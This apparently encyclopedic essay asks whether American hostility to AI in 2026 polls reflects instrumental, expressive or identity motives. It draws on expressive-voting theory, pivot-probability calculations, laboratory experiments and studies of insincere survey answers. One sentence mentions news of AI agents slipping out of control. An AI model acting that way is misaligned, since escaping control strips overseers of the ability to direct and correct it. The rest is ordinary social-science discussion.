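# Expressive, instrumental and identity motives in public opinion about AI

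## How hostile is the public to AI, and what could be behind it?

Polls in 2026 show broad hostility to artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Public opinion about AI includes what people think of the technology, the companies that build it and the laws that might govern it. Pollsters usually use "AI" to mean computer systems that do things people used to do, such as writing text, making images or deciding who gets a loan. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022, anyone with a phone has been able to try such a system, and polls about AI have multiplied.

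A poll answer shows which side a person takes but not why. Scholars of voting have long distinguished between instrumental and expressive motives. A person with an instrumental motive backs a law because of what it would bring about, while a person with an expressive motive backs it to make a statement. Group loyalty is such a common expressive motive that it needs its own name, the identity motive. These motives matter for AI because two people who give a pollster the same answer today may disagree when the evidence changes, a party leader changes course, or a legislature offers half of what they asked for.

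### Opinion in autumn 2026

Between September 24 and 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by probability sampling. It asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted that around the time of the interviews, leaders of the companies building the most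 advanced models were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump opposed one for fear of losing ground to China.

On October 21, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos published a poll that asked whether AI is good or bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% said bad and 42% said good, with 17% choosing "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". Respondents were almost evenly split on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. So at least 8% of the sample said AI was bad for society but not for them personally.

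Majorities on regulation are larger and more consistent across pollsters. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on a survey from early October, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies favored a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. The largest of these majorities is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, in which 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

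Few of these people want to get rid of AI. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from mid-September, also found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Half of Navigator's respondents named health and science among the things that made them most hopeful about AI. The public seems to object more to the speed of development, the lack of rules and the people in charge than to the existence of the technology. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

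The share of people who seem hostile to AI also depends on which answers a pollster offers. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good or more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, 53% said more harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on its yearly survey with Bentley University, which also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that survey, 52% chose the middle option, 39% chose more harm and only 9% chose more good. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* describes a Marquette Law School survey in which voters called AI a bad thing for society by 65% to 35%. The questions differ in other ways too (society or daily life, adults or voters), so subtracting one figure from another would be misleading. A fair reading is that about four in ten Americans are negative about AI even when offered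 a middle option, and that perhaps another fifth choose the negative side when they have to pick one.

Hostility to AI has clearly grown since 2025. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, in an earlier release with the same title and a sample of 1,397 adults, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) put the figure at 55%. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from February 27 to March 3, found that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, pointed out that of everything NBC asked about, only Iran and the Democratic Party had a worse balance of positive and negative views. In the Bentley-Gallup series, which goes back further, the "more harm" share was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in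 2026, so the public as a whole looks to have returned to roughly its 2023 view. The increase among adults under 30 looks new, with the share moving from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Public opinion of AI has changed little during 2026. The share that Quinnipiac put at 55% in March was 53% in September, after weeks of news about AI agents slipping out of control. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that general views of AI did not change between spring and summer, although opposition to data centers near people's homes rose. But AI has become more salient, meaning that it matters more to people when they vote or act, whichever side they take. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share including AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August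 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. AI is now level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%). When most people share a view on an issue but few make it a priority, a politician can go against them without losing much support.

Americans are unusually concerned about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% felt both equally, and 16% were more excited. In the United States, half were more concerned. Only Italy matched that, and in South Korea the figure was 16%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The survey was done before Americans' views of AI became more negative over the past year.

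Someone who tells a pollster that AI is bad may have a particular use in mind, or none, and British opinion varies by use. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, asked a British panel about eight uses and subtracted each person's concern from the benefit they saw. Benefit outweighed concern for reading cancer scans, facial recognition by police, language models such as ChatGPT and judging loan risk, while concern outweighed benefit for robotic care assistants, decisions on welfare claims, mental health chatbots and driverless cars.

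### Why heavy use settles nothing

While opinion soured, use soared. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, against 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Over about the same period the share who said AI made them angry went from 19% to 30%. (The sample filled quotas and was not random, so the changes deserve more trust than the exact levels.)

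Using AI does not show that the hostility people express to pollsters is insincere, because whether to use a tool and whether to want a law about it are separate questions. Suppose an office worker expects AI to destroy jobs like hers. If she gives up her chatbot, she loses an hour a day and no company lays off fewer people. A law would apply to everybody and might save the jobs. If she considers only outcomes, she should keep the chatbot and support the law, much as a motorist can drive to work every day and want a lower speed limit. Some users also have no choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

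In these surveys, how often people use AI is related much more to their mood about it than to their views on policy. In the Navigator survey, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the 66% of all respondents, and so did 57% of people who said they love the technology. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little. Mood differed more. Navigator's frequent users were more hopeful than anxious by 40% to 26%, while people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful by 58% to 11%. A single survey cannot show whether using AI makes people hopeful or hopeful people are more likely to use it.

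But the same numbers also fit an expressive account. Users who call for regulation in an interview give up nothing that day and can keep using the chatbot. So the gap between use and attitude could come from a public that has thought hard about consequences or from one that mostly wants to express displeasure.

The reasons people give don't settle what is behind their hostility to AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was the loss of jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Polls also record worries about outcomes. ABC News found that 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs, 62% that people will lose the ability to decide things for themselves, and 33% that humanity will go extinct. But pollsters wrote these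 lists and included only consequences, so someone who thinks AI is wrong in itself can't say so and may tick the nearest harm instead.

A few questions come closer. Rutgers asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures, and between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in those decisions. They may expect AI to decide badly, and they may also feel that people deserve to have a human decide, however well AI does it. In March, Quinnipiac tried to remove accuracy as a factor by asking people to suppose it was proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a person. Even so, 14% wanted to rely on the human alone, 3% on the AI alone, and 81% on both. Wanting both makes sense if the goal is the best result, but the 14% is harder to interpret because some of them probably didn't believe the premise. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026)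 asked directly whether it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. The rest agreed or took no side, and how many of them firmly believe it would be wrong needs closer study.

### Three people who oppose AI

Imagine three people who tell Ipsos that AI is bad for society and who would all vote for a law to restrict it.

Irene keeps the books for a chain of garden centers. She expects AI to wipe out clerical work and thinks towns like hers will empty when it does. She wants the law because she believes it would slow this down. If clerical jobs are still plentiful in five years, she will stop caring about the law.

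Tomas is a retired church organist. He sees a machine that composes hymns and writes condolence letters as an insult to the people who used to write them and mean them. He wants to put that on record. He would vote for the law even if he knew it would fail, and even if AI made everybody richer.

Priya is an illustrator. The people she works with, drinks with and admires oppose AI, and opposing it has become part of being an illustrator. If her colleagues came to accept the new tools, she probably would too, even without learning anything new about them.

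Irene's motive is instrumental. Tomas's and Priya's are both expressive, and Priya's is also an identity motive because she is expressing membership of a group. In *Expressive Political Behaviour*, Hamlin and Jennings (2011) try to give a firm definition of expressive behaviour, which the literature had treated loosely. They start from the point that every rational act aims at some benefit and so is, in a broad sense, instrumental. The distinction between instrumental and expressive motives therefore has to depend on where the benefit arises.

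They distinguish between benefits that result from an act and benefits that lie in the act itself. Irene's benefit is of the first kind. It comes only if the law passes and the jobs last longer. They then divide the second kind into plain enjoyment, as when a person eats a peach because it tastes good, and benefits that come from what the act means. Only benefits from meaning count as expressive. So a man who avoids chatbots because they irritate him benefits from the avoidance itself, but his motive is not expressive, because he is only avoiding something he dislikes.

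Hamlin and Jennings also exclude expressions that merely accompany an act. They count an expression only where the prospect of expressing something helps to bring the act about. A person who hits a thumb with a hammer may yell in pain, but nobody swings a hammer in order to yell. So the anger about AI that 30% of Americans reported to Rutgers does not by itself reveal an expressive motive. A driver furious about losing his job may still calculate his vote carefully.

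Hamlin and Jennings sort the literature on what people express into three families. The first is identity. The economist Arye Hillman defined all expressive benefit as confirming one's identity, but Hamlin and Jennings reject that definition as too narrow. The second is moral conviction. Tomas belongs here because his vote would mean the same to him if he were the last person to hold his view. The third combines social pressure, comfortable beliefs and self-deception. An illustrator who privately enjoys the new tools but denounces them in front of colleagues is under social pressure. From outside she looks just like Priya, but her opposition is far more fragile. Hamlin and Jennings cite the economist Timur Kuran on Eastern Europe before 1989, where public support for the regimes rested on pressure and collapsed quickly once it began to weaken.

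Few people have only one kind of motive, so the three opponents of AI are simplified. Hamlin and Jennings treat instrumental and expressive considerations as joint inputs to one decision, where they may reinforce each other or conflict. Irene may also enjoy telling the technology companies what she thinks of them, and Tomas may also worry about his granddaughter's job. Even someone who decides the outcome alone can choose for expressive reasons if those matter enough to them. As the number of voters grows, pivot probability, the chance that one person's vote decides the result, shrinks toward zero, so expressive considerations should count for more. For a whole public, it therefore makes sense to ask how much each motive contributes and which one prevails when they conflict.

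### Two confusions

A person with an instrumental motive can care about outcomes for other people as well as for themselves. Theusch fears for his own job, Irene fears for her town, and a person who votes for AI safety laws because she thinks extinction is possible is thinking of everyone. All three are weighing consequences. Political scientists call a judgment sociotropic when it rests on expected effects on society as a whole, and attitudes to AI look heavily sociotropic. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans thought that AI would reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Defining "instrumental" as "selfish" would wrongly turn most of the apparent concern about jobs into posturing.

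Expressive opinions can be both sincere and rational. Tomas believes every word he says. Hamlin and Jennings give the example of someone who writes to a local newspaper to complain, knowing that the letter will change nothing. Sending it is still rational, because the writer gets what he wanted from writing it. They also decline to call either expressive or instrumental preferences the true ones. A person can hold conflicting expressive and instrumental views after full reflection, so a setting that brings out only one of them gives an incomplete picture of the person. Expressive responding is different because it is insincere: the respondent gives a survey answer that signals a feeling or a loyalty but departs from what they believe. It happens, but most people with expressive motives have no need to misstate their beliefs.

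Expressive voting is easy to confuse with what the economist Bryan Caplan calls rational irrationality, in which voters hold pleasant but mistaken beliefs about policy because being wrong has no consequences for them. In Hamlin and Jennings's account of the difference, the expressive voter knows that a feel-good policy won't work and votes for it anyway, while Caplan's voter thinks it works. An opponent of AI who fit Caplan's description would sound exactly like Irene, forecasts included, but would have chosen the forecasts to suit an existing dislike of AI.

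### How to tell them apart

Irene, Tomas and Priya give the same answer to the same question, so we can tell them apart by changing something and seeing whose answer shifts. Four changes are useful, though none is a clean test.

Resistance to new evidence does not by itself prove an expressive motive. Evidence should change Irene's view and not Tomas's, and researchers use the term "consequence insensitivity" for opposition that would stay the same even if AI proved safe and beneficial. But Irene may distrust whoever supplies the evidence, and a Caplan-style believer may dismiss it even though the belief is about outcomes. Hamlin and Jennings suspect that good information would quickly shift beliefs of that sort but leave real expressive preferences unchanged. Caplan is less hopeful, since on his account people cling to the beliefs they like despite expert opinion.

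Personal stakes are a limited test of whether opposition to AI is instrumental. If opposition rises with people's exposure to AI at work, self-interest is probably part of the reason. If it doesn't, people may still have an instrumental motive, such as sociotropic concern, which is worry about AI's effects on society as a whole. Group differences are also hard to interpret, because illustrators, for example, share both an identity and a threatened income.

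Party cues, or signals from politicians about where their side stands, should sway people who see AI as a partisan issue. Priya identifies with her profession, so a statement from an illustrators' association would sway her but a senator's speech would not. Some people also follow their party for instrumental reasons, because they have no time to study AI policy and trust their side to have done so. This looks like loyalty in the data, but it is more like asking a knowledgeable friend.

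Irene will accept a compromise law if it saves some jobs. Tomas may see the same compromise as a betrayal and may prefer a symbolic policy that takes a stand but changes little in practice. Priya's reaction depends on whether the people she identifies with call the deal a victory or a sellout.

| What changes | Instrumental motive | Expressive motive, moral content | Identity motive |
|---|---|---|---|
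| New evidence about AI's effects | Opposition moves with the evidence, if the person trusts its source | Little change | Little change until the group changes its view |
| Personal stakes | Opposition rises with stakes if the concern is for oneself; little pattern if it is sociotropic | Little pattern | Follows membership, which may overlap with stakes |
| Party cues | Small effect, except where the party serves as a source of information | Small effect | Large effect where the group is the party; otherwise the group's own leaders matter |
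| Offer of a compromise | Accepts if it reduces the expected harm | Resists if it blurs the stand; may settle for a symbolic policy | Accepts if the group endorses it |

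## Why would voters and poll respondents express a stand instead of weighing outcomes?

One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gives up very little by using it to make a statement. This is the main theoretical reason to suspect that hostility to AI could be expressive, and it applies even more to polls, which decide nothing directly. The theory grew out of the older question of why people vote at all.

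### The calculus of voting

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs described voting as a decision like any other, in which a person compares the cost of going to the polls with the expected gain. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook extended this account in 1968, in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*. In their version a person votes if

pB + D > C

Here p is the pivot probability, the chance that the person's vote decides the result. B is how much better off the voter would be if their preferred side won. C is the cost of voting, mostly time and effort. D is whatever the person gets from the act of voting, regardless of who wins. Riker and Ordeshook's examples include the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen and of affirming loyalty to a party.

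Without D, almost nobody would be expected to vote in a large election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated p, the chance that one vote decides the election, a week before the US presidential election of 2008. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the state would be necessary for a national win by the chance that its vote would be tied if it was. The chance was 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter, such as New Mexico and Virginia. An average voter who stood to gain $10,000 from one candidate's victory could therefore expect to gain less than two hundredths of a cent by voting, yet about 130 million people voted.

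Adding D solves the puzzle, perhaps too easily. If people vote, D must have been large enough, and if they stay home, it wasn't. Ordeshook acknowledged this complaint in a retrospective, *William H. Riker and Peter C. Ordeshook. 1968* (2006), where he wrote that including D raised the question of whether it made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology. He added that he and Riker had mainly wanted to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is, a claim that evidence could refute.

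### From whether people vote to how they vote

D was meant to explain turnout. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued that the same reasoning applies to which side people choose. A voter who has reached the booth has already paid C. What remains is a choice between yes and no, and one of them may be more satisfying to say than the other. Call that difference in satisfaction E, and count it as positive when yes feels better. The voter then chooses yes if

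pB + E > 0

where B is what the voter gains if yes wins, and may be negative. The formula multiplies B by p and leaves E alone, because the voter gets the satisfaction of saying yes whatever the result. When p is one in a million, a $1,000 stake in the outcome weighs a tenth of a cent, and quite a faint E on the other side outweighs it.

Someone who buys a cake gives up the money it costs, but as Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019) explains in a comment on the book, a person who votes for X doesn't thereby give up Y, because the other voters decide which of the two everyone gets. An earlier article by Brennan and James Buchanan compared voting to cheering at a match, which fans do to show loyalty, without supposing that their own voice will win the game. Hamlin and Jennings agree that cheering is expressive but doubt that voting is much like it.

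The theory has an uncomfortable implication for democracy. If enough people vote for the more satisfying option, it wins, even if every one of them would have rejected it when deciding alone. In a table that the blog Gondwanaland reproduces, Brennan and Lomasky present this as a quasi-prisoners' dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly and all of them end up worse off. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, offer the British referendum on leaving the European Union as a possible case, since some people who had voted to leave in protest said afterwards that they would have chosen differently had they thought leaving was a real prospect. (What people say after a vote is weak evidence about why they cast it.)

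Having little to lose by taking a stand can also make people kinder. Brennan and Lomasky expected it to produce "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious", and thought that the secret ballot might favor the malicious ones. One person might vote against an AI company to support workers whose jobs are at risk, and another to spite some billionaires.

The low-cost theory builds on this argument to predict that people act more expressively as the outcome depends less on their own choice, because they then give up less by expressing themselves. Hamlin and Jennings call the instrumental benefit a person gives up by taking a stand the "price" of taking that stand.

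### A data center on the ballot

Ruth lives in a town where all 2,000 voters will vote on a measure to block a data center. She expects the data center to raise her power bills by $500 and wants to know how much her vote is worth to her in money.

She first needs to estimate p, the chance that her vote decides the result. Suppose she expects an even split, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so she sees about a two-in-three chance that support will fall between 45% and 55%. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that support falls in any given one-point band near the middle is about 8%. In a town of 2,000 voters, one point is 20 votes, so the chance of the exact split at which her vote is decisive is about 8% divided by 20, or 1 in 250. For n voters, the same reasoning gives a p of about 8/n.

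Ruth's instrumental stake is $500 divided by 250, or $2. In a state of 10 million voters, the same $500 would be worth $0.0004. Her stake also depends on the expected margin. If she expects 65% support for the measure, with the same uncertainty, an even split is three standard deviations from her best guess. That makes an even split about ninety times less likely, and her stake in the town falls to about 2 cents.

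We can't tell from this what motivates Ruth. She may resent both the company and the power bill, and either feeling alone would lead her to vote yes. The low-cost theory applies only to people whose motives conflict.

Carl, who lives on the same street, is an electrician who expects to earn an extra $500 from building the data center. He also despises the company behind it, and saying so on a ballot is worth $5 to him. If the decision were his alone, he would approve the project. As one of 2,000 voters, he votes to block it, because a vote to approve has an expected value to him of only $2. With these numbers, if the electorate were evenly balanced, he would vote to approve only if it had fewer than 800 people. If everyone in town were like Carl, they would vote down a project that they all wanted, and each would lose $500 in exchange for $5 worth of satisfaction.

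### Voters who care about other people

Ruth's $2 counts only her own loss. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out that an election affects many people at once and that voters may care about the others. Suppose that N other people would each lose B, and that the voter values a stranger's dollar at some fraction a of one of her own. Her instrumental stake is then

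p × (B + a × N × B)

As the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the election (p) falls, but the number of people affected (N) rises, so the two roughly cancel out. Suppose every voter would lose $500 and Ruth is only modestly altruistic, valuing a stranger's dollar at one cent of her own money.

| Election | Pivot probability | Stake from her own $500 | Stake from everyone else's $500 |
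|---|---|---|---|
| Town of 2,000, even split expected | 1 in 250 | $2 | $40 |
| State of 10 million, even split expected | 1 in 1.25 million | $0.0004 | $40 |
| Town of 2,000, 65% support expected | about 1 in 23,000 | 2 cents | 44 cents |
| State of 10 million, 65% support expected | about 1 in 110 million | $0.000004 | 44 cents |

The last column doesn't change with the size of the electorate. A mildly altruistic person could reasonably give up an hour to vote in the evenly balanced state election just to affect the outcome. So a small chance of casting the deciding vote does not by itself show that voters are expressive.

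The cancellation works only if p falls no faster than the electorate grows. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, reports a short proof of this by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over the vote share has a single peak, and uses the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning to show that p can't be much below 1/n unless the result is a foregone conclusion. So voting does some good on balance, roughly, when the average citizen would gain more from the preferred side's victory than the voter gives up by voting.

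Much smaller estimates of p exist, mostly because models differ in what they assume voters know. Tyran and Wagner mention a game-theoretic approach that puts p in a large election at about 1 in 8 billion. *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates* (Morton and Tyran, 2012) uses standard binomial formulas, which treat each voter as an independent draw with known odds, and gets about one in a trillion for 300 voters of whom two thirds favor one side. With known odds, a large electorate is as predictable as a long run of coin tosses. Real voters are less certain of the result, because polls miss and neighbors change their minds. Uncertainty is just as important in *Altruism and Voting*, a theoretical paper on turnout. It shows that altruism can bring large numbers of people to the polls, but that turnout in a large election typically falls close to zero if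 everyone knows what fraction of voters is altruistic.

The altruism reply is at its weakest where opinion is lopsided, and on AI regulation it often is. If a measure on independent safety standards went to the ballot with the 86% support that Quinnipiac found, and voters trusted that figure to within the same 5 points, the last column of the table would drop below a millionth of a cent. People who went out specially to vote for such a measure would have to be expressing something or doing their duty. (Support in a poll tends to shrink once a campaign against a measure begins, so a real contest would probably be closer.)

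But few people go to the polls for a single measure. A voter there to choose a governor can also mark the AI question with no extra effort, and for someone who cares only about outcomes, marking the preferred answer is never worse than marking the other one. So a tiny p lets people vote expressively but gives them no reason to. Experiments can test whether people do vote expressively, and whether they do so more as p falls.

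### Tests in the laboratory

In 1971, the economist Gordon Tullock proposed the thought experiment behind most of these tests. A person can choose whether to give $100 to charity, or a group can vote on whether to tax each member $100 and give the money to charity. Someone who would rather keep the $100 but likes to feel generous will refuse to donate and may still vote for the tax, because that vote costs them $100 only if it decides the outcome. In a large enough group, a majority could vote for the tax even though no member would have donated alone. Tullock called this "the charity of the uncharitable."

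Tyran and Wagner review experiments that test whether people vote to express a stand. Most of these experiments give participants money and let them choose between keeping it and using it more generously, while the experimenter varies p, the probability that a participant's choice decides the outcome. If the low-cost theory is right, the generous choice should become more common as p falls.

John Carter and Stephen Guerette ran the first such experiment in 1992. They thought Tullock's two situations differed in too many ways to compare directly, since a vote for the tax also takes money from unwilling neighbors and raises far more for the charity. So they had people decide individually whether to give money away, and varied the chance that the decision would take effect. The results weakly supported the theory, but that support disappeared when the amounts changed.

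In an experiment published in 2004, Tyran gave 220 students in classroom sessions about $10 each and had them vote in groups of 10 or 30 on whether to donate the money. In one version, everybody donated if the motion passed, regardless of how they had voted. In the other, only those who had voted yes donated. Tyran varied the share of yes votes needed to pass the motion from 1% to 99%, and asked the students how they expected the others to vote. For the first version, the low-cost theory predicts that people who expect a result far from the threshold will vote yes more often than people who expect a close call, because their vote is unlikely to affect whether they donate. Tyran did not find this pattern. Instead, the more yes votes students expected from others, the more likely they were to vote yes themselves, which he called bandwagon voting. It could count as expressive, since such voters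 seem to care more about being on the winning side than about the outcome.

If people join whichever side looks popular, polls that report hostility to AI could produce a little more of it, and news that opinion was becoming more favorable could reduce it. Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert found this bandwagon effect in 2013 among 418 people, whom they told how earlier groups had voted in similar referendums. People also voted more often for charities they thought important, which is an instrumental motive, and more often for a donation when they believed their vote was unlikely to decide the outcome, as the low-cost theory predicts. The study did not measure which motive mattered most.

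In a real vote the experimenter can't set p, the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome, because it depends on what everyone else does. In a 2009 experiment, Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni controlled p by drawing one voter at random and applying that person's choice to the whole group, so with ten active voters p was one tenth. Their 104 participants sat in groups of 4 to 24, and p ranged from 9% to 100%. Active voters could abstain for free or pay a small fee to vote for one of two options. One option paid them more, and the other was fairer and gave the group more money in total. The fair option's share of the votes rose as p fell. This is the clearest support for the theory of expressive voting, although the fair option still got less than half of the votes.

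When p, the chance that a person's vote decides the outcome, is low, people may stop paying attention, and careless votes for an equal split look just like expressive ones. To measure carelessness, Moses Shayo and Alon Harel (2012) added a third option that gave the deciding voter no more money and the other voters less, so nobody had a good reason to pick it. In their experiment, 360 people in groups of six divided $50, with p ranging from 24% down to 0.01%. Among voters with money at stake, 29% chose an equal split at the highest p and 40% at the lowest, a difference in the predicted direction but only weakly significant. The groups also included observers, who could decide the outcome but gained nothing from it. Between 75% and 100% of them chose the equal split, and p did not affect their choices.

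The largest of these studies, by Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad in 2014, found no effect. They put 459 people in groups of nine, gave each person $5, $10 or $15, and asked whether to pool the money and share it equally. Some groups decided by majority vote. In others, one randomly drawn member decided, and the rest said what they would have chosen. Overall, 49% of choices favored sharing. Political ideology predicted who favored it, but neither ideology nor money influenced people with power over the result any differently than people without it.

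Tyran and Wagner count two of nine studies as clearly supporting the low-cost theory, three as supporting it weakly and four as not supporting it at all. Later studies haven't settled the question. Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2022) ran a committee experiment on charitable giving. The theory predicts that larger committees and stricter voting rules, which both reduce p, will raise the share of votes for the donation, and the results were consistent with this. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, pointed out that people disagree about which option is the moral one. They had participants choose between equal incomes and a larger but unequal total, in electorates of different sizes. Voters on the left behaved expressively, while voters on the right did not. People without an ideological preference were more likely to abstain,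 especially in large electorates.

All of these electorates were small compared with a town's. Morton and Tyran ran online elections with up to 600 voters, who were a more varied group than the usual students. They included elections without an ethical option to see how often people vote against their own interest by mistake. Most people voted for whatever paid them more. Between 9% and 15% of those with a selfish reason to oppose the ethical option voted for it anyway, but that share did not grow with the size of the electorate. Another 10% to 15% voted against the ethical option, even though it also paid them best, to side with the expected majority.

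A sizeable minority will vote against their own financial interests, in small groups and large ones. It is much less clear whether they do this more as their vote matters less. That uncertainty weakens the case for the low-cost theory, but not necessarily for expressive motives, because people might enjoy taking a stand without considering what it might cost them. Tyran and Wagner note that ordinary people find probabilities hard to grasp and don't think about them when they vote. And if people overestimate their influence, as some experiments on the value of a vote suggest, they may keep voting based on outcomes in electorates so large that the theory expects them to stop.

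Most of these experiments also treat the selfish choice as instrumental and the kind choice as expressive. But someone who votes to give money to the poor so that the poor will have it is also acting instrumentally, and should vote the same way at every p. The observers in Shayo and Harel's groups, who were just as generous when their votes counted for more, may have been voting for this reason.

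Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied turnout. In some French presidential elections, people in overseas territories could still vote after exit polls from the mainland were public. Rebecca Morton and three colleagues estimated in 2015 that this news reduced turnout there by about 11%. Many people voted anyway, though their votes could no longer change the result. Coate, Conlin and Moro, in *The performance of the pivotal-voter model in small-scale elections*, studied 144 Texas referendums on liquor sales between 1976 and 1996, each with fewer than 900 voters. A model in which people vote because they might swing the result predicted turnout fairly well, but it predicted closer results than actually occurred. A model in which people vote to express how strongly they feel did better. These referendums are probably the nearest parallel to the local votes on data centers in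 November 2026, which also asked small electorates about one unpopular business. But a model of turnout can't show whether people are voting against their own interests.

### What a poll answer costs

A person who answers a poll has even less at stake than a voter. No number of answers brings a law into force, so p is practically zero and so is the price of expression. If the low-cost theory holds anywhere, it should hold in polls. (Some respondents may still answer instrumentally. Legislators read polls, and a person who wants strict rules for AI might exaggerate in order to influence them.)

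Mentioning a trade-off in a poll question does little to make respondents weigh outcomes, because the trade-off is hypothetical. People who told Quinnipiac that safety standards were worth slower development did not have to wait longer for a medicine or a better chatbot as a result. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin argue that such answers can't reveal what people really prefer as long as respondents lose almost nothing by choosing the expressive option. They cite the economists John List and Craig Gallet, who found in 2001 that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three when the question was hypothetical.

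The experiments give some idea of how much this could distort polls on AI. Like poll respondents, Kamenica and Egan Brad's powerless participants said what they would do without being able to do it, and they answered much like the people whose choices counted. In Shayo and Harel's groups, support for the equal split was 11 points higher when a vote had almost no chance of deciding the result. An effect of that size would not reverse the majorities for regulation in the American polls, which range from 66% to 86%, but it could account for a good part of a narrower result, such as the 57% who told ABC News that AI is bad for society. This comparison is rough because students dividing $50 are in a different situation from adults thinking about the future of work. Nobody knows whether answering without affecting the outcome changes opinions about AI by more or less than it changed the students'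 choices.

Researchers can also ask people about their motives, though people may not know their own motives. In Swedish surveys that Tyran and Wagner describe, most people had several reasons for voting as they did, including self-interest, social norms and the wish to express an opinion. The psychologist Jonathan Baron used survey experiments to test whether voters with strong moral convictions are expressive, and found evidence against it.

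### Do respondents mean what they say?

Expressive responding means giving an answer one doesn't believe, whereas an expressive opinion can be sincere. For example, someone who knows that unemployment is low may tell a pollster that it is high because the president belongs to a party they oppose. Researchers call this cheerleading and have found two ways to detect it.

One way to test whether survey respondents are expressing a stand is to pay them for correct answers. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and three colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which the parties' supporters tend to disagree, such as whether the deficit had risen under a particular president, and offered some of them small rewards for correct answers. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by more than half when people were paid for correct answers, and by about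 80% when they could also earn something for admitting that they didn't know. *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), by Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna, found that rewards for accuracy cut partisan bias in answers about the economy by roughly half. These results suggest that many people know more than their unpaid answers show, or are at least aware that they don't know the answer.

The other method is to ask about something that respondents can see. *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (Schaffner and Luks, 2018) surveyed nearly 1,400 American adults just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the size of the crowd was in dispute. Some respondents saw two unlabeled photographs, one of Trump's crowd and one of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and were asked which showed more people. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the photograph with the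 smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Few of the 15% had probably misjudged the picture, and most had presumably recognized it and answered out of loyalty.

But 15% of one side's voters is not a large share for a question that was in the news that week. Later studies mostly found less expressive responding. Adam Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, ran several experiments designed to discourage insincere answers about two rumors, that Obama was a Muslim and that federal officials had known in advance about the September 11, 2001 attacks. Support for the rumors barely changed, and he concluded that expressive responding was very rare. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair (2024), in *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, tested in several ways whether Republicans who said the 2020 election had been stolen believed it, and concluded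 that nearly all of them did.

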